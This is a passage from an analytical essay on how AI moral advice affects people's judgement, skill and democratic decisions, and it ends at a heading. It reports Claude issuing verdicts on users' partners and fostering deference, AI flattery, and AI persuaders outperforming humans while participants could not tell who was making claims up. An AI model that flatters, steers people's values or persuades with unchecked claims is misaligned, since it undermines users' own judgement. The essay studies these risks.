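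The AI did not have an advantage on every dilemma. On four, including one about moving unattended beach gear, participants favoured the AI less after reading the replies. Appiah had given clear instructions in these cases, while the AI had been more abstract, so participants may have been rewarding decisiveness rather than good moral reasoning. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Appiah attributed the AI's success to its persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average". An average could help someone with eccentric views, but it could also repeat a prejudice that most people share. Meincke and colleagues measured which advice people preferred, so their results do not show whether anyone's own judgement changed.

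### Moral advice in real conversations

In experiments, researchers decide what advice people see. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out what people ask for on their own. In *Who's in Charge?*, they report looking for signs of "situational disempowerment", which they define as the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

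Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could distort the decision in three ways:

- **Reality distortion:** The person comes to believe that the area is degraded scrubland, when it is really a forest with endangered species.
- **Value judgement distortion:** The person knows the facts and thinks the forest is ecologically important. During the conversation, they come under pressure, without realising it, to accept that economic needs should take priority.
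- **Action distortion:** The person still wants to protect the forest but is short of time, so they ask the AI to write their public comment. The comment does not express their position.

A person who sincerely puts jobs first is equally disempowered if an AI pressures them into defending the forest. The definition therefore concerns whether a judgement is the person's own, not whether it is right. Someone with cruel values could be fully empowered in this sense. Sharma and colleagues excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because they don't think an AI should empower harmful aims.

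According to Anthropic's summary of the research, about 1 in 2,100 conversations had severe potential for value judgement distortion, meaning that the user systematically handed moral judgement over to the AI, for instance by saying they trusted only its ethical guidance. About 1 in 210 had moderate potential, meaning that the user regularly asked the AI to settle what was right or wrong. A chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day, the volume Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, would have about 48,000 with severe potential each day.

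Personal topics carried the most risk. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions, compared with roughly 5 per cent for health, 5 per cent for society and culture, and below 1 per cent for software development. These figures combine all three distortions, but personal matters were also prominent when Sharma and colleagues looked at value judgements alone. Users most often wanted a verdict on someone in their life, and many asked whether their own behaviour was right or whether a relationship could work. In some conversations Claude called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them.

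### Why the study measures potential

A transcript rarely shows what someone valued before a conversation or what they did afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for disempowerment rather than actual harm. They compare this potential to a patient's dependence on a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands the illness. The doctor could use this power to override the patient's wishes, but a good doctor would not.

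They also searched for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of action distortion in 0.018 per cent of conversations and of reality distortion in 0.048 per cent, but none of value judgement distortion. Finding none proves little, because people may not notice that their values have shifted, and those who regret following advice may never return to say so. However, some users who asked for a verdict may have compared it with their own view and sincerely agreed.

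The rates are also approximate, because another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the conversations. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a difference of one level can mean rating a conversation moderate instead of mild.

Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Personal topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the change in topics cannot fully explain the increase. New Claude models appeared at about the same time. The kinds of users who leave ratings may also have changed, and better models may have made fewer basic errors for people to complain about, which would make personal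 conversations a larger share of the sample.

Users gave higher than average approval to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three forms of distortion. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users' value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, but it stayed high among people who had adopted false beliefs. A company that trained its model to maximise immediate approval could therefore teach it to issue moral verdicts. Sharma and colleagues used artificial prompts to test one of the preference models that score answers during training, and found that it neither clearly encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers. They also acknowledge that high approval may reflect a robust human desire to defer.

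### Does a changed judgement mean worse reasoning?

These findings do not show that AI advice erodes moral reasoning. Human advice influenced participants about as much, and few people would conclude that asking a friend for advice damages one's judgement. AI advice may differ from human advice in how often people ask for it. In a later paper, *Justification optional* (2026), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl suggest that advice from any source offers an easy escape from a dilemma, and that chatbots may worsen the problem by making advice on almost anything easy to get.

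A changed judgement may also be a better one. Suppose the benefits officer intends to freeze a payment, but an AI aid shows that the household is two months behind with the rent, so the officer decides to telephone first. An experiment that recorded only the change would not distinguish this officer from one who followed the aid's advice without reading the explanation. Trolley cases are especially unsuitable for detecting improvement because people disagree about the right answer.

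Some changes look harmful. Cheng and others, cited by Sharma and colleagues, found that flattery from AI made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else. But this is evidence against flattery in particular. A good friend or a well-designed aid might encourage the same person to apologise.

To judge whether advice damages people's reasoning, we need to know how it changed their minds. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish deferring to an adviser from evaluating the reasons oneself. Deference is often sensible on factual matters. Most of us accept a physicist's word that there are more than four phases of matter. It seems stranger to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a priest or an ethics professor says so. Philosophers have objected that someone who defers in this way does not develop moral understanding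 and is not acting authentically. Deference and evaluation can also occur together, when someone finds a reason convincing and gives it extra weight because they trust the adviser.

Others care more about the result and think people should defer to any adviser that makes better moral decisions. This view has some merit, since a person who stands to gain from breaking a promise has good reason to distrust their own judgement, and deferring to someone impartial may be more responsible. Sharma and colleagues likewise count deference as disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic value judgements or actions that conflict with the person's values.

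### Separating reasons from deference

In three experiments with British participants, Landes and colleagues tested which process was at work. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that they could get $300 for it online. GPT-4o wrote the advice, which recommended either keeping the promise or taking the extra money.

In the first experiment, 189 people received advice attributed to either ChatGPT or a philosopher. Altruistic and egoistic advice produced answers roughly 13 points apart on a 100-point scale. The supposed author made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

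In the second experiment, 490 people first put their own questions to a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to be either useful or useless. The useless version told someone with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and keep three kinds of potted plants. Participants rated the useless version much lower, yet its later advice on the dilemma was about as persuasive. The chatbot's record was evidently not why people followed its advice. They might have been judging each reason on its merits, or deferring to anything that sounded sensible.

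The third experiment, with 663 people, tried to separate these explanations by keeping the egoistic recommendation the same and changing the accompanying text. One group read good reasons, another read only a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and a third read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply. Good reasons were not significantly more persuasive than none. Absurd reasons backfired, moving people about seven points towards the altruistic option. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation if it seems good enough and contains no obvious warning signs.

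This is the best evidence so far that people often defer to moral advice, but it does not show that reasons had no effect. The first two groups together moved 8.4 points towards the egoistic option, and the group without reasons moved 6.9, so the group with reasons must have moved about ten. Landes and colleagues had planned for a sample that could reliably detect a gap of roughly nine points, so they could easily have missed a gap of three. The good reasons may also have been weak, since most people already know why an extra $100 is attractive. However, participants said the good reasons raised more new considerations and made them rethink more. *Justification optional* found the same pattern in a preregistered experiment with 1,269 people. Participants accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them, whether it came from a chatbot or a human.

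Both experiments compare averages, so they can't identify which individuals deferred. Researchers could help identify them by telling participants afterwards that a coin flip had determined the recommendation, then asking for their judgement again. Participants who had relied on the adviser's authority would no longer have a basis for their new judgement, while those who had accepted a reason could keep theirs. Researchers could also withdraw the reason but keep the recommendation. If the officer learns that the household is not behind with the rent after all, but still telephones first because the aid recommends it, the reason was not what persuaded them.

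A further test would present new cases without advice. An officer who understood why arrears matter should ask about them in the next file, and should treat a household differently if it has savings to cover a six-week freeze. An officer who merely deferred to the aid might telephone everyone, or go back to freezing payments once it was off. Researchers would need to repeat the test weeks later, because Landes and colleagues measured judgements within a single session and suspect the changes may be short-lived.

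## Can relying on an aid reduce personal autonomy and moral skill?

A benefits officer uses the risk score every working day for years, far longer than the experiments on moral advice lasted. Over that time, the officer could lose the ability to judge a case without the score, or come to hold values they never chose. No study appears to have tracked moral skill for that long, so the concern is based on a philosophical argument, studies of other skills, and short experiments on bias and opinion.

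### Competence and authenticity

Most research on AI and autonomy has looked at the people affected by decisions, such as job applicants and prisoners seeking parole, but *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) looks at the people who make them. It divides autonomy into competence, the mental abilities needed to act on one's values, and authenticity, which requires that those values really be one's own. Both can vary from one area of life to another, so an officer might lose autonomy in assessing claims but not in other areas. Some losses are also harmless. For example, a programmer may lose nothing important if they can write less code unaided than before but produce better software with an AI assistant.

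An opaque aid can reduce competence from the first day, because it gives few signs of when it is failing. A radiologist can see that a patient has not held their breath during a scan, and knows the image will be unreliable. A risk score of 70 looks the same whether the model learned from thousands of similar files or from none. An officer using the score knows only how accurate it is on average, and can't tell which files need a closer look. The work feels smooth, and nothing prompts the officer to doubt it. Buijsman and colleagues describe this as a problem of metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking.

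One of their examples is NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient asking for opioids may be addicted. It screens the patient's entire history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet, so it could wrongly flag a pet owner. A doctor can correct this mistake by asking about the purchases, and software could flag prescriptions from vets. But doctors who prescribe more than the system advises risk being labelled overprescribers and losing their licence. They are still competent to judge the case but have much less freedom to act on their judgment, and training would not restore that freedom.

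Relying on an aid can also erode competence more gradually, through lack of practice. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which auditors who had worked mainly with audit-support software were less able to perform audit tasks than others with similar experience. Financial professionals reported that the more they relied on AI, the less they knew about their customers and about how to do the work unaided. Doctors had less confidence in their own diagnoses after relying on such systems. The evidence is uneven, because the financial professionals were assessing their own knowledge, the auditors may have differed in other ways, and doctors who became less confident may have been overconfident before.

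An aid can also prevent people from acquiring a skill. In another study they cite, students reviewed each other's work with an AI tool that prompted them to improve their comments. When the researchers removed the tool, the comments became shorter and more generic. The students may never have learned to write good comments without the prompts, rather than having lost the ability. The distinction matters to an employer because a refresher course might restore an experienced officer's skill, but a new recruit who never learned it would need to be taught from the start.

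### Values that shift unnoticed

People's values change throughout their lives, and most of these changes don't threaten authenticity. Buijsman and colleagues propose that a change can be authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it. Otherwise the person cannot ask whether it fits their deeper commitments. For example, an officer who has slowly come to suspect everyone who moves house often, and who has no way of discovering this, cannot decide whether to keep that attitude.

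Two experiments suggest that an aid can influence people's judgements even after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute had people classify medical images with help from an AI that made systematic errors. Participants later repeated those errors when they classified images alone. Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant biased towards one answer. Participants' posts leaned towards that answer, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and only 30 per cent when it contradicted that opinion.

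Neither experiment quite shows a loss of authenticity. Misreading an image is not a change of values, though a changed opinion about social media comes closer to one. Both experiments also tested people soon after they had used the AI. Above all, people who fail to notice an influence may still be able to notice it. The condition requires only that they can reconsider their opinions and keep or drop them, and participants who learned about the assistant's bias could have done so.

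The condition may also count too many ordinary influences as threats to autonomy. A new officer picks up attitudes to claimants from colleagues, usually without noticing, and few people would say that this destroys the officer's autonomy. A shared model may be different because it influences every officer in the same direction, whereas colleagues disagree with each other.

Buijsman and colleagues consider changed values harder to repair than lost competence, and this seems right. If officers can no longer assess a file without the score, they will probably find out when the system crashes. But officers whose sense of fairness has shifted will judge the shift by their new standards, and may see nothing wrong.

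### How much judgement does a user hand over?

Whether any of this happens depends on how people use an aid. *What does “delegation” mean in LLM use* (Mühlhoff, 2026) classifies uses of language models by how much judgement the user delegates and how much epistemic control the user keeps, meaning control over the knowledge behind the decision. The user's prompts provide evidence of both, because they record which part of the work the user handed over. The invented examples below show how the two dimensions can combine in the benefits office.

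| Judgement delegated | Control over the facts | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|
| Little | High | Reads the file, decides, and asks the model to correct the grammar of the letter |
| Little | Low | Asks for a summary of a forty-page file and decides from the summary alone |
| Much | High | Reads the file, asks whether a freeze is justified, and adopts the answer |
| Much | Low | Pastes in the unread file, asks for a decision and a letter giving reasons, and signs it |

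All four officers send letters that look much the same. Mühlhoff argues that using a language model is defensible only if it remains a tool. The user must control the underlying knowledge, judge independently, and be able to justify the decision and take responsibility for it. Without these conditions, delegation threatens to become "moral abdication", and the officer who signs without reading the file comes closest to it. Mühlhoff's case studies are automated grading in schools and the termination of contracts in public administration, where the interface and the institution's description of the task can hide how much judgement people have delegated.

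The officer who relies on the summary is the hardest to classify. This officer appears to make the whole decision, but the model has already filtered the facts. If it omits a line about rent arrears, it has in effect treated the arrears as irrelevant. So the two dimensions are not fully independent, because selecting facts involves judging their relevance.

It is unclear how often people actually hand over their judgement. Sharma and colleagues saw a potential for situational disempowerment in some Claude users, and some of these users told the chatbot that it was "better at the moral math". But *The social consequences of AI delegation*, a preprint about people who use language models in place of their own deliberation, describes the evidence for actual delegation as uneven. Many people who consult a chatbot may still do their own thinking.

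### The deskilling argument

Moral deskilling is the loss of skill in moral judgement through lack of practice. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, set out the argument for soldiers, and returned to it in an influential article in 2015. It has five steps:

1. Acting well reliably takes moral skill, the ability to see what a situation calls for. Good intentions are not enough.
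2. People develop this skill through repeated practice, in which they learn from mistakes and from those who already have it.
3. Practice needs occasions, meaning situations in which a person has to make the judgement.
4. Machines that make the judgement take those occasions away.
5. People who rely on such machines will therefore lose moral skill or never develop it.

Vallor takes the idea of practice from Aristotle. Besides a rule against lying, an honest person has learned whom to tell the truth, when, and how much of it, by telling the truth in many different situations. One of Vallor's military examples is close to a decision aid. Researchers at West Point, the American military academy, developed an algorithm that ranks the most valuable targets in a terrorist network. If officers also relied on algorithms to decide whether to kill or capture a target, and with what weapon, it is hard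 to say where they would learn to make such decisions.

The argument also casts doubt on human oversight. To overrule a machine competently, a supervisor needs expertise in the kind of decision it makes, and gains that expertise by making such decisions. The first supervisors of a new system have this expertise from their earlier careers, but their successors may not. The loss of skill could therefore go unnoticed until a generation of staff retires, and a study of experienced officers over a few months would not detect it.

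Vallor adds that even if machines made better decisions than people, it would be regrettable if people could no longer make those decisions, much as it would be sad if nobody could make beautiful objects by hand. This is a claim about value, which no experiment could confirm or refute. The third step is not really empirical either, since practising judgement means exercising it on some occasion. The argument depends on the second and fourth steps, which are claims about how people learn and how machines affect their work. Vallor accepts that whether a technology causes deskilling "is an empirical question" that depends on the context of use.

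### Does moral skill need this particular practice?

There are two objections to the second step. One is that people might learn moral judgement by thinking and reading. The Australian National University's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence* project acknowledges this possibility in a research plan but expects to reject it, because someone with no relevant experience is unlikely to notice what matters in a situation. For example, an officer can read that a freeze causes hardship and still miss the signs of it in a file.

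The other objection is that people bring moral skill from the rest of their lives. According to Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, the deskilling argument relies on the idea that military virtue is a separate kind of virtue that only war can teach. If that were true, most modern soldiers would see too little combat to acquire it, and civilians would have no basis for judging the army they are supposed to control. Hovd's example is Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing troops to stop the My Lai massacre in 1968. Thompson grew up in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and he had been a boy scout and an active churchgoer. Hovd thinks that someone with this background could also have supervised autonomous weapons responsibly.

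One biography isn't enough to decide the question, especially since Thompson was also a trained officer who could see what was happening. But the objection does weaken the argument as it applies to a single job. A benefits officer who raises children, cares for a parent and quarrels with neighbours gets plenty of moral practice outside the office. The job may teach something narrower, such as which details in a file suggest that a household is close to eviction.

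Hovd's objection is weaker the more people use aids outside work. If the same officer also asks a chatbot whether to forgive a friend and how to answer an angry sister, the officer gets less of the practice that was supposed to carry over into the job. Hovd believes deskilling is more likely to come from changes in what an institution can do than from changes in individual character. On this view, a city that ended home visits after buying the score would have lost moral skill even if every officer stayed as perceptive as before.

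### Does an aid remove occasions for practice?

Vallor's main examples are weapons that select and attack targets while a human has a moment to intervene. An AI adviser leaves the decision to a person, who formally keeps the opportunity to exercise judgement and loses it only if they stop using it. Analysts in the farming study often neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which shows that this can happen within an hour. However, they might have overlooked some of the choices they faced even without AI, and an aid that pointed those choices out would have created opportunities for judgement.

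The Australian National University plan describes a second way deskilling can happen, even if people keep looking at every case. People tend to defer to automated systems, many of which give verdicts without reasons. If an AI replaced a country's highest court and issued rulings without explanation, lawyers would learn to predict the rulings and gradually stop thinking about what justifies them. New recruits in the benefits office might become very good at guessing a file's score without ever asking whether a freeze would be fair. Language models do give reasons, which may reduce this risk for people who examine those reasons.

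Poszler and Lange (2024), in *The impact of intelligent decision-support systems on humans’ ethical decision-making*, reviewed 45 publications and found proposed mechanisms in both directions. They explain much of the disagreement by separating two kinds of aid. A process-oriented aid helps a person work through a decision, for example by supplying facts, questioning a justification or pointing out a contradiction. An outcome-oriented aid steers the person towards an answer that follows from principles somebody chose beforehand. The publications suggest several ways in which the design of an aid could matter:

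- **Attention:** An aid can alert people to a moral issue, or leave them so little time that they fall back on shortcuts.
- **Distance:** It can make the people affected more vivid, or hide them behind a screen.
- **Ownership:** It can help people reach a decision they recognise as theirs, or let them feel that the machine is in charge.
- **Practice:** It can exercise their reasoning, or reduce their work to approving and vetoing.

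Poszler and Lange propose that deskilling increases as an aid moves from guiding the process to steering the outcome. This is plausible, but most of the work they collect on moral deskilling is argument rather than measurement. They do cite an experiment by Ebrahimi and Hassanein on the mechanisms of attention and distance, in which users of a data-analysis tool recognised moral issues more readily when it showed them demographic information about the people in the data. This is evidence that an aid can help people notice something while they are using it, but it doesn't show whether they would keep noticing it without the aid.

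Poszler and Lange also describe process-oriented aids as neutral, which is too generous. An aid that shows the officer a household's rent arrears but not the cost of incorrect payments to other taxpayers favors the household. Even a system that only asks questions directs the officer's attention to some considerations over others.

Research on managers makes a similar distinction but puts more weight on working conditions. According to the University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026), Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues studied *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, which managers build up through experience, reflection and dealing with people. They expect managers to lose this wisdom if they use generative AI as a shortcut under intense time pressure, but to benefit from AI if they know they will have to justify their decisions. Because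 AI often explains its answers poorly, managers who must justify a decision have to work out the missing reasoning themselves.

The University of Bath says that research "finds" this, but the article presents a theoretical model and appeared in a theory journal. Part of the model also fits poorly with the experiment on innovation proposals, in which evaluators followed GPT-4 more often when it gave a rationale. Gaps in an explanation encourage thought only if people notice them, and fluent prose makes them easy to miss. The model also gives no clear prediction for the benefits officer, who works under both sets of conditions at once, with twelve minutes per file and the blame for any mistakes.

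### What happened to the endoscopists

The Australian National University plan states that research "cannot await a longitudinal study" of moral skill, and proposes laboratory experiments instead. In one, participants would have a chance to cheat after a task in which either they or a machine had made the moral decisions. This would test whether automation makes people less honest for the next few minutes, but not whether they lose moral skill over years. There is apparently no direct long-term study of moral skill, and the nearest analogue is a study of doctors who look for growths in the bowel.

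Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after. The drop of six percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 1.6 to 10.5, remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

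This looks like rapid deskilling, but the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI. The doctors were also busier, with colonoscopies rising from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, so tiredness or haste could explain part of the decline. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture. Randomised trials have generally found that such systems raise detection, yet the detection rate with AI in the second period was only 25.3 per cent, lower than the doctors had achieved without it in the first. Either the doctors' own searching had deteriorated so far that the AI could not make up for it, or something else had changed at the centres.

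The study also can't distinguish a lost skill from a lost habit. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth may scan the screen less actively when the system is off but recover after a few days without it, whereas a lost skill would take retraining to restore.

The result applies best to noticing, the part of moral judgement that resembles searching an image. An officer who expects the system to flag every vulnerable household may stop looking for the signs, just as the endoscopists may have stopped looking for growths. The result applies less well to weighing and justifying decisions, because two good officers can disagree about a freeze, whereas a laboratory can confirm whether an adenoma is present. People also practise moral judgement everywhere, while endoscopists practise their skill almost entirely at work. The study makes it more credible that professionals can lose some of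 their alertness within months, but it provides little evidence about whether they would become worse at moral reasoning as a whole.

### Some lost skills do not matter

Calculators have made most people worse at mental arithmetic, and hardly anyone minds. In *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, Brian Patrick Green points out that few people in rich countries could now run a subsistence farm, and that this is partly good because it frees them for other work. If an aid handled some moral questions reliably, losing the skill to answer them unaided might also be acceptable.

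Buijsman and colleagues reply that calculators are far more reliable than AI systems, and that a calculator's serious failures are easier to spot. People can rely on a calculator without practising long division, but the officer still needs to be able to assess a file in case the score is unfair to people who move often. Standards also change, and a model trained on old decisions tends to reproduce old values, so somebody has to be skilled enough to see when a rule that once seemed acceptable no longer is.

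### Freed attention may go to harder cases

The more hopeful reply is that people will gain skill elsewhere. Vallor concedes that computers have so far produced as much upskilling as deskilling, because they freed many workers from filing and copying for more demanding tasks. Brian Green compares morality to flying. Airlines use the autopilot for the uneventful part of a flight and leave the difficult parts to pilots, who keep the skills they most need. AI might likewise handle the easier problems so that people can concentrate on the hardest ethical ones. Wood and Rebera (2026) give this idea some support in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, where they argue that judgement may be treated as a finite resource. If it is, using less of it on routine files would leave more for the others.

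Unlike pilots, who know in advance when they will land, an officer does not know which file will be hard. The warehouse worker's file looks routine until someone notices the arrears, and noticing them is part of the skill. People also learn from easy cases. The Australian National University plan draws on the old observation that when automation handles all the simple tasks, people are left with only the hardest ones and lose the training that the simple ones provided. Wood and Rebera believe that people can use opaque systems responsibly if they have well-developed character and judgement, which makes it more important to know where the next generation will develop them.

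The reply also assumes that employers will let people keep the time they save. Suppose the score cuts the work on each of the officer's two hundred weekly files from twelve minutes to eight. That saves 800 minutes a week, enough to give the twenty hardest cases an extra forty minutes each. But the city could raise the weekly target to three hundred files, and the officer would have no more time for hard cases than before. Whether the officer gets the extra time therefore depends on a staffing decision that is separate from the software. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom (2017)*, Vallor doubts that automation will keep creating new and richer kinds of work as it has in the past, because technical, political and economic conditions may prevent it.

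### Unaided judgement is often poor

People who make the deskilling argument can also overestimate how well people made decisions before they had aids. People overlook morally relevant facts and make errors of logic. A researcher whom Poszler and Lange cite calls the gap between how moral people are and how moral they could be the "moral lag problem". Before the city bought the score, some officers probably opened inquiries because a claimant had been rude or had a foreign name. An aid that took those decisions away from them would have given them fewer chances to act on prejudice.

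Practice improves judgement only if people find out when they were wrong, as Vallor acknowledges in the second step of her argument. An officer who never learns what a freeze did to a family could decide ten thousand cases and become more confident without becoming more skilled. The officer may then have little skill for the aid to destroy. This seems to me the most serious of the replies, because it means that nobody can measure a loss of skill without first measuring how well people judged before the aid arrived.

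The city may still have reason to preserve the skill. Officers with poor judgement may still catch an absurd recommendation, and their prejudices differ, whereas a flaw in the score affects every claimant to whom it applies. Vallor suggests automating only where human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate, and preserving opportunities for practice elsewhere. That would require evidence about where people judge badly, which most organisations do not collect.

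Besides aids meant to teach, several proposals would let people keep practising while they use an aid. Buijsman and colleagues recommend that people and machines do separate tasks, so that nobody's main job is to correct a machine. They cite a Swedish breast-screening study in which one radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently, and a warning from either led to further examination. The radiologist therefore kept reading scans as before. The benefits office would need a different rule, such as requiring the officer's judgment and the score to agree before the city opens an inquiry, because acting on a concern from either one would subject more families to a freeze.

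The city could also withhold the score from a random tenth of the files, which is close to what the Australian National University plan recommends. Each officer would then judge twenty cases a week unaided. If the city recorded how those households fared, the officers would get the feedback the old system never gave them. A few years of such records would also supply some of the long-term evidence the debate lacks.

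## Can AI advice weaken democratic decision-making?

AI advice could weaken democracy if it leads officials to make decisions that neither they nor the people affected can explain. A benefits officer, for example, exercises power in the public's name, so the public has a stake in whether the officer can still judge a file without an AI score. AI advice could also change citizens' political opinions directly. And if most people consult the same few models, a majority of thousands may largely reflect those models' advice instead of thousands of separate judgements.

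### Decisions that citizens cannot follow

Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. Humans may still be in the loop, so the benefits office could qualify. Danaher's concern is legitimacy, the property that gives a public body the right to coerce people. The argument is short:

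1. Legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and understanding.
3. Such reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to wherever there is room. The workers understand that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher fears that government could end up in the same position by adopting one useful system after another.

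One possible objection to the first premise is that citizens need to know only what a system is for. Danaher replies that a state that treats people as moral equals must let them examine the factors it uses against them, at least in outline. A possible objection to the second premise is that engineers should build systems people can understand. Danaher sees three obstacles to this: companies and agencies keep their methods secret, people often can't tell why a machine-learning model produced an output, and programs interact in combinations too complex for anyone to understand.

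Danaher does not conclude that governments should give up algorithms, which can find tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss and, with careful design, might be less biased than officials. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* disputes how opacity undermines legitimacy, arguing that it does so only by leading to violations of the public's rights and of obligations towards the public. If that is correct, a city might legitimately use a score that few people understand, provided claimants still received reasons, a hearing and a remedy.

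### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefits in advance, based on parents' estimates, and checks them later. It used a risk model to choose which applications to examine. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model had learned from examples of correct and incorrect past applications. It scored each new application on several dozen risk factors, including "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". The administration approved low-scoring applications automatically. It suspended payment on the highest-scoring ones and passed them to an official, who was not told why the score was high.

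The officials could then label a parent a fraudster, however small the error. They were under pressure to do so because the administration had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its detection methods. The administration often refused to tell parents which document was missing when they asked. Officials themselves also searched for suspects by nationality. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality.

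The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, describes the "all or nothing approach" in the law that made these accusations ruinous. A parent who could not prove part of their own contribution to the childcare costs had to repay the whole year's allowance, sometimes about €30,000 a year for several years. The government's legal adviser had recommended individual assessments in 2009. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the highest administrative court upheld the harsh interpretation until October 2019. Between 2012 and 2019 the administration found 25,000 to 35,000 people guilty of malice or gross negligence, without adequate grounds in 94 per cent of cases. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

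Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal, which seems fair. The case fits Danaher's argument in that neither the officials nor the parents could examine the score. But the most objectionable factor was a yes-or-no question that anyone could have understood, and it was hidden by secrecy rather than by the complexity of machine learning. A parent who was given a full explanation of the score would still have owed the whole year's money. The search for Ghanaian applicants suggests that officials would have singled out foreigners without the model, though perhaps on a smaller scale.

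The affair also shows that a democracy can slowly correct such a system. Lawyers, journalists, the ombudsman and individual members of parliament exposed it, and the Venice Commission concluded that the mechanisms of the rule of law eventually worked. But a later official inquiry warned that the same thing could happen again unless officials changed how they viewed people's constitutional rights, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

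### Must somebody bear the weight of a decision?

Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that handing high-stakes decisions to AI would degrade people's dignity even if the AI, unlike the Dutch model, were fair and always right. Someone facing life in prison or refused a life-saving treatment deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what it means for that particular life. Judges and doctors, because of their roles, owe this to defendants and patients. A judge who reports a system's output without endorsing it as their own judgement does not meet this obligation.

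Susienka extends the argument to citizens, who share responsibility for their society's laws. Having to apply a law to a particular person keeps people asking whether the law is right. If software applies it, they may stop asking and stop seeing the law as theirs to change. The Dutch affair gives this some support. The Venice Commission reports that case managers in the field warned about the policy's effects, but that senior managers ignored the warnings or never received them.

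One objection is that a defendant might prefer an impartial machine to a prejudiced judge who feels the weight of the decision. Susienka accepts that people with experience of biased courts may want this, and would not necessarily stop them, but sees the preference as a symptom of lost trust that societies should try to restore. This concedes a lot, because if defendants may give up their claim to a human decision, the duty to provide one is less fundamental than the argument first suggests. In the Dutch case, human officials were involved, but their involvement gave parents little of the respect Susienka describes.

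The argument's requirements are also easier to meet with a decision aid than with a machine that decides alone. A judge can consult an aid, disagree with part of its advice, and still take responsibility for the sentence. Susienka doubts that being able to override the machine is enough, because people under pressure rarely do it.

### AI against expert persuaders

Citizens can also lose influence if somebody else's AI changes what they want from government. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, that tested how well AI can do this. In three, participants rated a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. The AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders.

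| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research, on issues they chose | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Practice against the AI and a study of its replies | 4.1 |
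| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which persuaders were making things up.

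In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) also found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people.

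Most of the effect on attitudes wore off. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

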